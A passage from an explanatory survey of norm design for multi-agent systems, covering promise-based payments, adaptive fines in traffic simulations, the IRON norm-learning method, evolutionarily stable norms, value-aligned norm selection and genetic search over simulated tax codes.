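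Promises of 10 are larger than necessary, since promising 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would make the same choices dominant. The smaller promises are also safer if the agents can make deals with each other. With promises of 10, two agents who both choose the fast provider collect 16 in total, compared with 10 when they choose different providers, so they could gain by triggering the payment and sharing it. With the smaller promises, choosing the same provider earns them at most 8 in total.

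Monderer and Tennenholtz prove how much the cheapest scheme costs for any single outcome of a finite game. For each agent, take the most it could gain by deviating while the others stick to the desired outcome. The price is the sum of these gains:

price of outcome z = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ]

Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, zᵢ is the action the designer wants from it, xᵢ is any action it could take, and z₋ᵢ denotes the actions the designer wants from everyone else. The price is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because then nobody gains by deviating. Both ways of splitting up in the example are equilibria, so the promises only had to select one.

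In the token game, by contrast, securing full contribution costs 4 × 6 = 24 tokens every time the game is played, because each of the four players can gain 6 by deviating from it. The organiser would pay 6 to each player who contributes everything, plus a tiny bonus if someone else withholds. The bonus breaks the tie between contributing and withholding, and costs nothing when everyone contributes. The only free outcome is the one in which nobody contributes. Promises are therefore a very good tool for coordination problems, where agents need help settling on one of several stable outcomes, but an expensive one when each agent is tempted to free ride.

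The result in the provider example is also unequal, since agent 1 gets 6 and agent 2 gets 4. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an interested party that can send signals to the agents can achieve, at no cost, outcomes that depend on chance, provided they are equilibria. For instance, it could toss a coin to decide who gets the fast provider, which gives each agent 5 on average.

### Revising fines while the system runs

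So far the designer has known what agents gain by breaking a norm, but in practice this may be a rough estimate. The designer also may not know whether obeying the norm helps. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose a supervisor that starts with a guess and corrects the fines as evidence comes in. The supervisor needs an estimate of the most that different types of agents would pay to break the norm, but it learns from observation how many of them break it and what happens when they do.

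They tested it on a simulated ring road with 40 or 100 cars, sometimes with an obstacle in one lane. The city wanted short trips and few stationary cars, and it enforced a speed limit with a fine that could differ between traffic conditions. The supervisor repeats the following steps:

1. It enforces the current fines and records whether drivers obey the limit and whether traffic meets the city's objectives.
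2. It updates a Bayesian network, a model that stores how likely the objectives are under each combination of traffic conditions and driver behaviour.
3. If the objectives are met too rarely, it calculates how much the share of violations would have to change.
4. It picks the fine whose predicted effect comes closest to that change, then starts again.

Suppose traffic meets the objectives 90% of the time when drivers obey and 40% of the time when they don't, and the violation rate is 60%. The objectives are met 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% of the time. If the city wants 80%, the violation rate has to change by (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.4, from 60% to 20%. Suppose also that 60% of drivers would pay up to 2 to speed, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. A fine of 3 leaves at most 30% with a reason to speed, and a fine of 4 leaves nobody. The supervisor picks 3, because 30%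 is closer to the 20% target, and then checks what drivers actually do.

With four possible fines in each of four traffic conditions, there were 256 combinations. Across six scenarios, this method needed 4.98 steps on average to find a good one. A simpler version, which worked out only whether violations should go up or down, needed 14.73. Three search methods that ignored the traffic data averaged 92.39, but one very poor method inflates that figure, and the best of the three needed 31.48. In two of the six scenarios, the simpler version was slower than the best method that ignored the data.

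In the hardest scenario, most drivers were cautious and the speed limit was only 3 metres per second. Only 10 of the 256 combinations worked, and all of them needed some drivers to break the limit. In light traffic with an obstacle, for instance, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. The city could not have met its objectives if it had made speeding physically impossible. This is a strong argument for sanctions when the designer isn't sure that the norm is right.

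In the experiments, the supervisor detected every violation and had accurate information about the mix of driver types. Real designers will have neither advantage, and errors in the estimated budgets would lead to the wrong fines, at least at first. Adjusting the fine also can't fix a badly written norm. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, a later paper by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, uses data from the running system to revise the prohibition itself.

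### From an instrument to a search space

Before an algorithm can search for good norms, the designer has to write the chosen instrument as a list of adjustable quantities. The norm must also concern something agents control. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that a traffic authority can't simply prohibit collisions, because drivers do not directly choose whether to collide. It can prohibit high speeds if there is evidence in the data that they lead to collisions.

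A prohibition can be defined by a condition that activates it, a state that it forbids, and a deadline that ends it. For example, a driver who enters a school zone may not exceed 30 km/h until leaving it. A search could adjust both the zone's boundaries and the speed limit. Enforcement adds the size of the sanction and the probability of detection. If the sanction isn't money, the designer still needs to rank the options by severity, and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) assumes that any two sanctions can be compared.

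Each quantity needs a range. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and fines from 0 to the most an agent can pay. If the designer knows the most that any agent would pay to break the norm, the designer can skip fines much above that amount, since everyone already complies. In the ring-road study, no driver would pay more than 2, so fines of 0, 1, 2 and 3 covered every case.

Other limits link several quantities. Suppose the organiser of the token game can collect at most 15 tokens from any player and can spend at most 12 tokens a round on checks that cost 10 each. The norm requires every player to contribute at least c tokens, and anyone caught falling short pays a fixed fine. A player who contributes nothing gains 0.6c, so the organiser's choices have to satisfy

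- 0 ≤ c ≤ 10
- 0 ≤ fine ≤ 15
- 40 × detection probability ≤ 12
- detection probability × fine ≥ 0.6c

The budget limits the detection probability to 0.3, so the expected fine is at most 4.5 and c can be at most 7.5. In whole tokens, the organiser can enforce a contribution of at most 7, which brings the group's total to 56.8. If the organiser demands all ten tokens, self-interested players will contribute nothing and the total will be 40.

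The last constraint assumes risk-neutral agents who know the detection probability. If the designer doubts this, it is better to leave the constraint out and use a simulation to find out who complies. The designer then has more candidates to test, but won't rule out norms that work on real agents for reasons the formula ignores. Even in this small game, combining every whole-token contribution and fine with seven detection probabilities gives 11 × 16 × 7 = 1,232 candidates.

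## Building a set of rules from observed conflicts or a list of candidates

Some norms have no rate or fine to adjust. A rule such as "give way to cars on your right" is either in force or not, and the designer has to decide which rules to combine. Even 20 candidates give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible norm sets. The designer also has to find the candidates, either by observing conflicts between agents or by asking people to propose rules.

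### Learning prohibitions from collisions

*Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presents IRON, a program that writes norms from conflicts observed while a system is running. IRON doesn't need information about the agents' goals, but someone has to define what counts as a conflict, such as a collision between two cars. This definition acts as a very simple value function, in which states with a conflict are bad and all others are fine.

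Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment, both drive on, and they collide. The method assumes that the cars' actions one step earlier caused the crash. It records what each car could see at that step and that both went forward. It then proposes a prohibition for that situation, for example that a car may not go forward if it sees another car on its right.

IRON keeps a norm only if it is both effective, meaning that obeying it prevents conflicts, and necessary, meaning that violating it leads to conflicts. Suppose cars meet in this way 100 times. They obey the new rule 80 times and crash 4 of those times, and they break it 20 times and crash 15 of those times. The rule's effectiveness is 76/80 = 0.95 and its necessity is 15/20 = 0.75. If only one of the 20 violations had ended in a crash, the necessity would be 0.05, and the rule would mostly make cars stop when they didn't need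 to.

The second score depends on some cars breaking the rule. If every car obeys, the designer can't see whether the rule was needed, so regimenting a norm (making it impossible to break) removes this evidence.

Writing one rule per crash soon produces a long list, so IRON also merges rules. If it has separate rules for meeting a car, a bus and an ambulance on the right, and all three perform well, it can replace them with one rule for any vehicle. According to Alcaraz, the extended version of IRON generalises once it has enough evidence and returns to more specific rules when a general one underperforms. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues found in *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* that IRON's successor, SIMON, generalises on less evidence and ends up with fewer rules. The risk is that a rule may cover situations that go untested until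 something goes wrong in them.

*IRON*, by Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, reports that the IRON method produced norms that helped cars avoid collisions in simulated traffic. The method also works outside traffic if another event can take the place of a collision. *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities*, by Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues, applies it to a simulated online community, where that event is a user's complaint about content.

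IRON can only fix problems that its definition of a conflict covers. Mashayekhi and colleagues pointed out that a right-of-way rule can keep one driver waiting indefinitely. IRON would not detect this because nobody crashes. It also evaluates each rule on the evidence so far and does not search for the best possible norm for a whole record of behaviour, a problem that Dell'Anna and colleagues proved to be NP-complete.

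More recent work considers what agents want and when a norm should stop applying. Alcaraz discusses Riad and Golpayegani's utility-based successor to IRON. Alcaraz's 2026 thesis includes an algorithm that extracts the reasons why a norm stops applying in a given context and the reasons that can reinstate it. IRON can narrow a rule that performs badly, but a list of reasons also shows people why an exception exists.

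### Rules that self-interested agents go on obeying

IRON's norms prevent conflicts as long as agents comply with them. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues looked for norms that agents would have no reason to abandon. Their method detects conflicts much as IRON does, but it treats each type of conflict as a game and lets several possible norms compete.

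At the junction, a car that collides gets a reward of 0, a car that stops and avoids a collision gets 0.7, and a car that drives through safely gets 1. There are four candidate norms: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. The program hands each one to a quarter of the cars, watches what happens, and calculates each norm's fitness, which is the average reward it earns. Recent results count for more than old ones. It then updates the share of cars that use each norm:

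new share = old share + old share × (norm's fitness − average fitness)

For example, suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. A car that never gives way always crashes when it is on the left, because neither norm makes the car on the right stop. When it is on the right, it gets through half the time, so its fitness is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. A car that gives way to the right scores 0.7 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so its fitness is 0.6. The average fitness is 0.425, so the share that gives way to the right grows from 50% to 50% + 50% × (0.6 − 0.425) = 58.75%. The difference in fitness stays at 0.35 whatever the mix of cars, so "never give way" eventually dies out.

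A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a car that switches to another norm does worse. The table shows what a single car earns when all the others give way to the right:

| Norm the car uses | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
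| Give way to the left | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Giving way to the left is stable for the same reason once everyone does it. Which of the two becomes the norm depends on which happens to be more common early on.

Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two crossing roads on a 7 × 7 grid. The cars took an average of 54 rounds of 200 time steps each to settle on a set of norms. The program found 64 situations that needed a norm. In those where one of two cars had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time. Where both cars had to stop, for example because of a crash ahead, they always learned to do so.

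The cars were less careful about keeping their distance from the car in front. In 10% of cases they settled on driving on instead of stopping. This can be rational with these rewards, since stopping always earns 0.7 and driving on earns 1 unless there is a crash, so driving on is better whenever the risk of a crash is below 30%. This is the main reason the final norm sets prevented only about 93% of collisions.

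Morales and colleagues also varied the reward for stopping, to represent drivers who mind delays more or less. When it was 0, the same as for crashing, cars settled on never giving way, and the norms prevented no collisions. When it was 1, the same as for driving through, cars settled on always giving way and stood still indefinitely. This prevented every collision, but it amounted to the useless ban on all motion that Shoham and Tennenholtz had warned about. The method worked best when the reward was 0.7 or 0.8.

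Morales and colleagues tested stability separately in 100 simulations. Every car started with the same evolved norm set, and in each of 400 rounds they added cars with randomly chosen alternatives. The original norm set's share sometimes fell when many cars were added at once, but it had prevailed in every simulation by the end.

A stable norm isn't necessarily good for the group. In the four-player token game, a norm of withholding would displace a norm of contributing, because a player always earns more by withholding. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't serve a goal that conflicts with the agents' own, and they suggest adding sanctions. The method is useful for coordination problems, where agents need a rule and will willingly follow one. Designers can also use it to identify norms that won't survive without enforcement.

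### Picking the best consistent set

Parliaments and online platforms often have the opposite problem, with more proposals than they can adopt. By November 2017, 11 consultations on Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens take part in lawmaking, had produced 1,411 proposed articles. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) argues that a computer could help choose among them according to the values each one supports.

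The candidates may clash or overlap. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) describes three ways two norms can be related, two of which come from earlier work on online synthesis. Two norms are exclusive if they can't both be in force, such as letting everyone cross a border freely and making everyone show a passport. They are substitutable if either is enough, such as requiring a passport and requiring an identity card. One norm generalises another if it already covers what the other requires, as making all travellers fill in a customs form covers making foreigners fill one in. A norm set is sound if it contains no exclusive or redundant norms.

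Serramia and colleagues then score each candidate. The decision maker states how far the norm supports each value, from −1 (works fully against it) to +1 (fully promotes it), and ranks the values. The method turns the ranking into weights, giving each value the combined weight of the values just below it plus a little extra. The score is

score of a norm = Σ over values of (support for the value × weight of the value)

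and the score of a norm set is the sum of its norms' scores. The little extra is a random number, which prevents ties. It also means that if the ranking doesn't say which of two values matters more, chance may decide.

Picking the highest-scoring norms first doesn't always work. Suppose rule A scores 5, B scores 4 and C scores 3, and A excludes both of the others. Someone who starts with A has to stop there, with a total of 5. The best sound set is B and C, with a total of 7. An integer program finds it by giving each rule a variable that is 1 if the rule is in force and 0 if it isn't:

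maximise 5a + 4b + 3c

subject to a + b ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1

Each exclusion and each pair of substitutable norms adds one constraint. The full version can also account for the norms' costs, a budget limit, and how many of the proposals the norms represent.

Anyone can check the eight combinations of three rules by hand, but with thousands of rules the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. Commercial solvers still do well on many instances. Serramia and colleagues ran 27,000 experiments on a desktop computer. Without values, the hardest type of problem took an average of 1.6 seconds with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Adding values made little difference. With 5,000 norms and random links between norms and values, the median time rose from 199 to 227 seconds. The median fell slightly when at least half the norms supported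 only the less preferred values, because the solver could discard those norms early.

The relations between norms mattered much more. Problems were easy when many norms generalised others, since choosing a general norm eliminates all the norms it covers, and hard when most relations were exclusions. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) confirmed this with 10,000 problems of 500 norms each, and found that the hardest ones had relations between about 10% of all pairs. With hardly any relations, the solver has little to check, and with very many, few sound sets remain. Most of these problems took less than a second to solve, but the solving time for the hard type grew exponentially with the number of norms and passed the one-hour limit above 3,000 norms. The 1,411 French proposals might therefore take seconds or many minutes, depending on how they conflict.

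For most decision makers, supplying the data is probably harder than running the solver. Scoring 1,411 proposals on ten values takes 14,110 judgements, and nearly a million pairs of proposals might clash. The researchers generated the scores and clashes at random for their experiments, but in practice people would have to supply them. An error in the scores could easily matter more than a slow solver.

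### Using rankings instead of scores

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) requires only a ranking of the values and a list of which values each norm promotes. It avoids numerical scores because few people could say whether a passport check supports safety at 0.6 or 0.8.

The method has two main steps. The first, lex-cel, ranks individual norms. A norm that promotes the top value ranks above any norm that doesn't, and the next value down breaks ties. The second, anti-lex-cel, ranks sets of norms by how many top-tier norms they contain, then by how many second-tier norms, and so on.

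They illustrate it with seven candidate rules for an airport border. One lets everyone cross freely, which promotes free movement. The other six, such as a security check, promote safety, and none of them can be in force alongside free crossing. At most three of the six can be in force together, because some are substitutes and some cover others. Suppose the society prefers free movement to safety. The 2018 method gives free movement a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, so free crossing scores 2 and three safety rules score 3 in total. It therefore picks the safety rules, despite the society's preference. The 2020 method picks free crossing, because it ranks one norm that promotes the preferred value above any number that promote the less preferred one.

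This comparison counts only the values that a norm promotes, which is a little unfair to the older, 2018 method because that method also allows negative support. If free crossing works fully against safety and each safety rule works fully against free movement, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each safety rule scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the older method also picks free crossing. But the problem returns if the harm is slight. With a support of −0.1 instead of −1, free crossing scores 1.9 and the three safety rules together score 2.4. Serramia Amoros notes that, in general, adding up scores can favour a large set of mediocre norms over a small set of excellent ones.

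At the other extreme, the ranking method never lets a lower-ranked value outweigh a higher-ranked one. If free movement ranks first, a rule that makes crossing the border very slightly easier would beat any number of rules that prevent serious accidents. This suits values that should never give way to others, but most people would accept some inconvenience in return for a lot of safety. Serramia Amoros partly addresses this with a version in which norms can promote or demote values to different degrees, expressed as labels instead of numbers.

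An integer program can solve the ranking version too. It gives each norm a weight larger than the combined weight of all the norms in lower tiers. At the airport, free crossing gets 7 and the six safety rules get 1 each. With ten tiers of ten norms, a norm in the top tier needs a weight of 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion. Weights that range this widely can cause rounding problems in a solver.

The ranking method also assumes that every candidate is beneficial, so adding a norm always improves a set if the set stays sound. The same is true of the 2018 method for any norm with a positive score when values are the only criterion. IRON, by contrast, drops unnecessary norms. A society that used only the selection methods could end up with many individually reasonable rules.

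Both methods resolve a clash by leaving out one of the norms. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) looks for a consistent set of the most important and relevant norms, but lets the designer choose the policy for settling conflicts, such as letting a specific rule override a general one, as legal systems often do. The paper also extends the method so that directly conflicting norms can both be adopted. All of this happens in advance, so agents don't have to use resources reasoning about norms while they work.

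### From judging actions to scoring norms

The 2018 method doesn't explain where the support numbers come from. Serramia Amoros derives them from judgements about actions, drawing on the ethics literature. For each value, a value judgement function states how praiseworthy it is to perform an action (P) and how praiseworthy it is to skip it (S). Both run from −1 to +1, with negative numbers for blame, and they can't both be positive or both negative. The support that a norm gives to the value is then

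- (P − S) / 2 if the norm makes the action obligatory,
- (S − P) / 2 if it prohibits the action,
- ε × (P − S) / 2 if it permits the action, where ε is between 0 and 1.

The decision maker sets ε, and a higher number favours permissions over obligations.

These formulas favour obliging people to do good too strongly. Giving to charity is praiseworthy, but few people would blame someone who doesn't. Philosophers call such actions supererogatory, meaning that they go beyond duty. With P = 1, S = 0 and ε = 0.5, making donations obligatory scores 0.5, while permitting them scores 0.25. Serramia Amoros corrects for this by multiplying the score for obliging a praiseworthy action by how blameworthy it is to skip it. The obligation to donate then scores 0, and the permission still scores 0.25. If skipping the action were completely blameworthy, the obligation would score 1 and the permission 0.5.

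Serramia Amoros applies the corrected formulas to agents that find rubbish in their way and can throw it aside or take it to a bin. Throwing it aside saves time but may hurt someone. The two values are civility and timeliness, and the preferred one counts double:

| Preferred value | Best norm set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | Prohibit throwing rubbish aside, permit taking it to a bin | 0.85 |
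| Timeliness | Oblige agents to throw it aside | 1.2 |
| Neither | Permit throwing it aside after checking that this is safe | 0.45 |

The middle row shows that the method optimises whatever it is given. When it has only two values and timeliness ranks higher, it requires agents to do something that may injure others.

Survey data can supply the judgements. In 2023 the same research group used data from the European Values Study to decide whether countries should permit adoption by homosexual couples and divorce, comparing two values, permissiveness and religion. The method recommended permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. These recommendations closely follow majority opinion, and the formulas include no protection for the people a prohibition would affect. A designer who wants such protection would have to add it as a separate value or as a constraint.

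### Judging a norm by its content or by its results

All the selection methods score a norm by what it tells agents to do. Montes and Sierra object that only the outcomes of a norm show how far it promotes a value. The token game supports their objection. With weak enforcement, a rule that everyone must contribute can be worse than no rule at all, though nobody could tell this from its text, which looks ideal for cooperation.

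Adding up scores also assumes that norms don't affect one another. "Give way to the right" and "give way to the left" each prevent collisions, so both would score high for safety. If both are in force, two cars that meet at a junction must both stop, and neither may move. A decision maker can mark the two rules as mutually exclusive, but has to notice the problem first. With thousands of norms, the decision maker will probably miss some harmful combinations, including combinations of three or more norms that no list of pairs can capture. A simulation that measured travel time would reveal the gridlock.

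However, simulated results are only as reliable as the simulated agents. In the traffic study, changing the reward for stopping from 0.7 to 1 brought every car to a standstill. The language models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested also behaved very differently under identical rules. A score based on results can therefore become outdated when the agents change, while a score based on content doesn't depend on them. In many cases, including most of the French proposals, a credible simulation may not be possible.

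The content of a norm can also matter apart from its effect on outcomes. Suppose everyone in a town would give to charity whether or not the law required it. A value function based only on how much money each person has gives the same score to a law that requires donations and a law that merely permits them. People who care about freedom would still see a difference, and the formulas for obligations and permissions can express it. To add freedom to the description of the system's state, a designer would have to examine the content of the norms.

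Montes and Sierra's objection is convincing for values that concern outcomes, such as equality of wealth. Whether a tax reduces inequality is a factual question, and a guess about it shouldn't outweigh a good simulation. A rule's content is the better guide to whether the rule is acceptable in itself. Assessing content also takes much less work than simulation, so a designer with a long list could use it to narrow down the candidates and then simulate those that remain. Ten remaining candidates form at most 1,024 norm sets. At 500 runs each, the number Montes and Sierra used, testing all of them takes 512,000 runs, which is feasible if each run is short.

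## Tuning tax rates and fines by simulation and genetic search

A tax rate can take any value from 0 to 100%, so a designer cannot simulate every possible tax code, as they could every combination of ten candidate rules. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm to decide which tax codes to simulate. The algorithm starts with random norm sets, combines the better ones into new sets, and repeats. Hjelmblom's *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* had already used a genetic algorithm to design norms before a system starts running, but it aimed at efficiency, whereas Montes and Sierra aim at moral values.

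### The simulated society

Their test case is the taxed society described earlier, with 200 agents, ten evaders and starting wealth between 0 and 100. Each of the ten rounds goes as follows:

1. The program ranks the agents by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40.
2. Law-abiding agents pay a percentage of their wealth into the common fund. Each group has its own rate.
3. Evaders pay nothing unless the authorities catch them. A caught evader owes the tax plus a fine, or everything it has if the bill is larger than that.
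4. The fund grows by 5%. Each group receives a fixed share of it, which its members split equally, evaders included.

Four norms govern this process:

| Norm | Adjustable quantities | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tax collection | A tax rate for each group | 0 to 100% of wealth |
| Redistribution | A share of the fund for each group | 0 to 100%, adding up to 100% |
| Detection | The chance of catching an evader in each round | 0 to 50% |
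| Punishment | The fine, as a percentage on top of the tax | 0 to 100% |

Montes and Sierra cap the detection probability at one half because real tax authorities struggle to find evaders. The norms have 12 quantities, but the last redistribution share follows from the other four, so the designer can choose 11 freely. Trying just ten settings for each would mean simulating 100 billion norm sets.

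### How the genetic algorithm works

The search has these steps:

1. Create 100 norm sets with random quantities inside the permitted ranges.
2. Estimate each norm set's alignment from 500 simulated runs.
3. Hold a tournament to choose a parent: draw two norm sets at random and keep the one with the higher alignment. Hold another to choose a second parent.
4. Combine the parents into two children. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough children to replace the population.
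5. Simulate the children, then replace the five worst with the five best norm sets from the previous generation.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new population, unless a stopping rule applies.

The best norm set wins every tournament it enters, and one in the middle of the ranking wins about half. Mediocre norm sets therefore still have some children, which keeps the population varied.

Many genetic algorithms treat candidates as strings of bits and swap pieces between them. Tax rates are continuous, so Montes and Sierra use a method called intermediate recombination. In its standard form, it sets each quantity in a child to

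child's value = a + r × (b − a)

where a and b are the parents' values and r is a random number between −p and 1 + p, drawn afresh for each quantity. Montes and Sierra set p to 0.25. If the parents tax the middle group at 20% and 40%, the child's rate can fall anywhere between 15% and 45%. With p at 0, children would always lie between their parents, and the population could only narrow.

Because some children land outside that interval, Montes and Sierra leave out mutation, the random changes that genetic algorithms often add to explore new possibilities. But without mutation, if all 100 norm sets come to share the same fine, no child can ever have a different one, since the formula produces new values only where the parents differ.

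Recombination can also break the rule that the redistribution shares add up to 100%. Montes and Sierra mention only that they made adjustments for this, though they have published their code. One simple repair is to divide each share by the total. For example, shares of 25%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 15% add up to 110%, and dividing each by 1.1 gives 22.7%, 18.2%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 13.6%. Another option is to use the same r for all five shares. The child's shares then add up to 100% because both parents' shares do, and the program only has to reject negative shares.

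Keeping the five best norm sets from the previous generation, called elitism, prevents the search from losing its best result. It can also preserve a norm set that was merely lucky in its 500 runs, so the winner is worth scoring again on fresh runs. The search ends when a norm set's alignment passes 0.9, after 50 generations in a row without improvement, or after 500 generations in total.

Many other optimisation methods follow a gradient, which means they calculate how the score changes with each quantity and move in the direction that raises it. That would require a formula linking alignment to the tax rates, and Montes and Sierra have only simulation results. The scores can also jump, since a tiny change in a tax rate may have no effect on a run or may push one evader into the poorest fifth and change the fairness score by 0.2. A genetic algorithm can handle this because it only has to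 compare the scores of different norm sets. Montes and Sierra also recommend such methods for larger systems, and name simulated annealing as an alternative.

### The norms for equality

The norm set that the search found for equality has an alignment of 0.95, which corresponds to an average Gini index of 0.025. It catches evaders 44% of the time and fines them 61%. The table shows its tax rates and shares, along with a rough calculation of what the first round does to the average member of each group if everyone pays:

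| Group | Wealth before | Tax rate | Share of fund | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 20% | 20% | 23 |
| Second | 30 | 29% | 22% | 38 |
| Middle | 50 | 26% | 19% | 51 |
| Fourth | 70 | 35% | 26% | 65 |
| Richest | 90 | 27% | 13% | 76 |

The tax rates are fairly similar across groups, so richer agents pay much more in absolute terms, while the payouts differ far less. The average agent in the poorest group pays 2 and receives 15, while the average agent in the richest group pays 24 and receives 10. The gap between them shrinks from 80 to about 52 in one round. Montes and Sierra see the moderate rates as a compromise, because taking much more from the rich could make them swap places with the poor.

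Judging by the five group averages, inequality falls mainly when the authorities pay the money back, although Montes and Sierra suggest that it falls mainly when they collect the taxes. The Gini index across these averages starts at 0.32, is still 0.31 after the tax, and drops to 0.21 after the payout. The index measures relative differences, and a tax that takes about a quarter of everyone's wealth barely changes those. The payout reduces them because 15 units are a far larger proportional gain for an agent with 8 than for one with 66.

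The same kind of calculation explains why most evaders end up among the richest agents. An evader pays 1.61 times the tax in 44% of rounds and nothing in the others, so on average it pays 0.44 × 1.61 = 71% of what a law-abiding agent with the same wealth pays, and it receives the same payout. (Montes and Sierra's wording could mean that the fine is a percentage of the evader's wealth, but then evaders would lose money by evading, which doesn't fit their success.) Ten rich evaders among 200 agents have little effect on the Gini index, so stopping them would barely have improved the result the search was optimizing.

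The search's contribution is also unclear. Suppose every group paid a flat 27% and received an equal share of the fund. Each round would leave 73% of any difference in wealth between two law-abiding agents, and ten rounds would leave 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. A flat tax would have been a harder baseline to beat than the one Montes and Sierra used, which had no taxes.

### The norms for fairness

For fairness, the search found a norm set with an alignment of 0.93, meaning that on average 96.5% of evaders finished in the poorest fifth. The detection probability of 45% and the fine of 56% are close to those in the equality norms, but the taxes and payouts are very different:

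| Group | Wealth before | Tax rate | Share of fund | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 1% | 2% | 13 |
| Second | 30 | 30% | 23% | 54 |
| Middle | 50 | 37% | 42% | 92 |
| Fourth | 70 | 72% | 24% | 54 |
| Richest | 90 | 66% | 9% | 44 |

Montes and Sierra argue that these norms rely more on moving money away from the groups where evaders are likely to be than on heavy fines. Evaders who escape detection rise into the upper groups. The norms take a large part of those groups' wealth and move it towards the middle, where most agents are law-abiding. The poorest group pays almost nothing and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it has little chance of moving back up.

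But the high tax rates hurt evaders only when the authorities catch them, since undetected evaders don't pay the tax either. A caught evader owes 72% × 1.56 = 112% of its wealth in the fourth group and 66% × 1.56 = 103% in the richest group, so it loses everything it had before the payout. A moderate fine is enough because it is added to such a high tax. Almost every evader is caught at least once, since the chance of going ten rounds without being caught is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. Montes and Sierra also found that detection and fines contribute substantially when they broke down the effect of each norm.

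This greatly harms law-abiding agents. In the rough calculation, an agent that starts with 90 and obeys every rule has 44 after one round, while one that starts with 50 has 92. The poorest group contains about 38 law-abiding agents at the start, and its low payouts hold them back just as they hold back evaders. The fairness score doesn't measure this harm. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) makes the related criticism that the method doesn't examine in detail whether the path the society takes is acceptable.

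### What the tax example cannot show

The agents in this society make no decisions. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, whatever the norms are. Montes and Sierra did this to keep the example simple, but as a result the simulation doesn't show how people would respond to these taxes. Under the equality norms, evading saves an agent 29% of its tax on average, so many of the 190 law-abiding agents might stop paying if they could choose.

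No norm set in the search space gives a risk-neutral agent that looks one round ahead a reason to pay its taxes. Even with the highest permitted detection probability and fine, an evader pays double the tax half the time, which on average equals the tax it owed. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the mix of agent types, as in Fagundes and colleagues' work on enforcement.

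The model's economy is also unusually favorable to taxes. Agents earn nothing and private wealth doesn't grow, but the common fund gains 5% every round, so higher taxes make this society richer. A tax of 100% with equal payouts would make all the law-abiding agents equally wealthy after one round and do no economic damage. Montes and Sierra say that the model is not a reliable picture of real tax policy.

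Montes and Sierra call the norm sets "optimal", but better ones may exist, because the search stops as soon as it finds an alignment above 0.9, as it did for both values. They report one norm set for each value, and another search might return quite different rates with a similar score. For instance, under the equality norms the fourth group pays 35% and the richest group 27%, which may be an accident of the search. A designer shouldn't read much into any individual rate without repeating the search several times.

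The designer runs the whole search before the norms take effect, and so has to know in advance which agents will take part. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that this approach doesn't suit open systems, where agents come and go and the norms may have to change with them.

### Testing real policies in simulated cities

Researchers at Montes and Sierra's institute have since helped to model real policy questions in Barcelona, including household water consumption in *Modelling domestic water use in metropolitan areas*. The later study closest to the tax example is *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, in which Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) tested six policies that were in force or under discussion in parliament. They wanted to know whether policies that discriminate against poor people make inequality worse.

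They simulated 100 agents over four months and drew the agents' ages, incomes, rents and other characteristics from data on four districts of the city. Unlike the taxpayers, these agents make decisions. Each has needs, such as food, shelter, financial security and friendship, which become more urgent until the agent acts on them. In its free time, the agent picks the action it expects to do most for its urgent needs. Its options depend on its money and on whether it is employed, unemployed, retired or homeless.

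An organisation that works with homeless people helped the researchers label three of the policies as discriminatory. With six policies that are either on or off, there are only 64 possible norm sets, so Aguilera and colleagues didn't need a genetic algorithm. They ran each one ten times and measured the Gini index of the agents' wealth at the end. The table shows what each policy did on its own, compared with having none of them:

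| Policy | Label | Change in Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Not discriminatory | Decrease |
| Minimum income for people with no money | Not discriminatory | About +3.5% |
| Housing for homeless people | Not discriminatory | About +3.5% |
| Fines for sleeping on the street or petty crime | Discriminatory | About +3.5% |
| Prison for those who can't pay the fine | Discriminatory | +18.3% |
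| Eviction of people who run out of money | Discriminatory | +4.7% |

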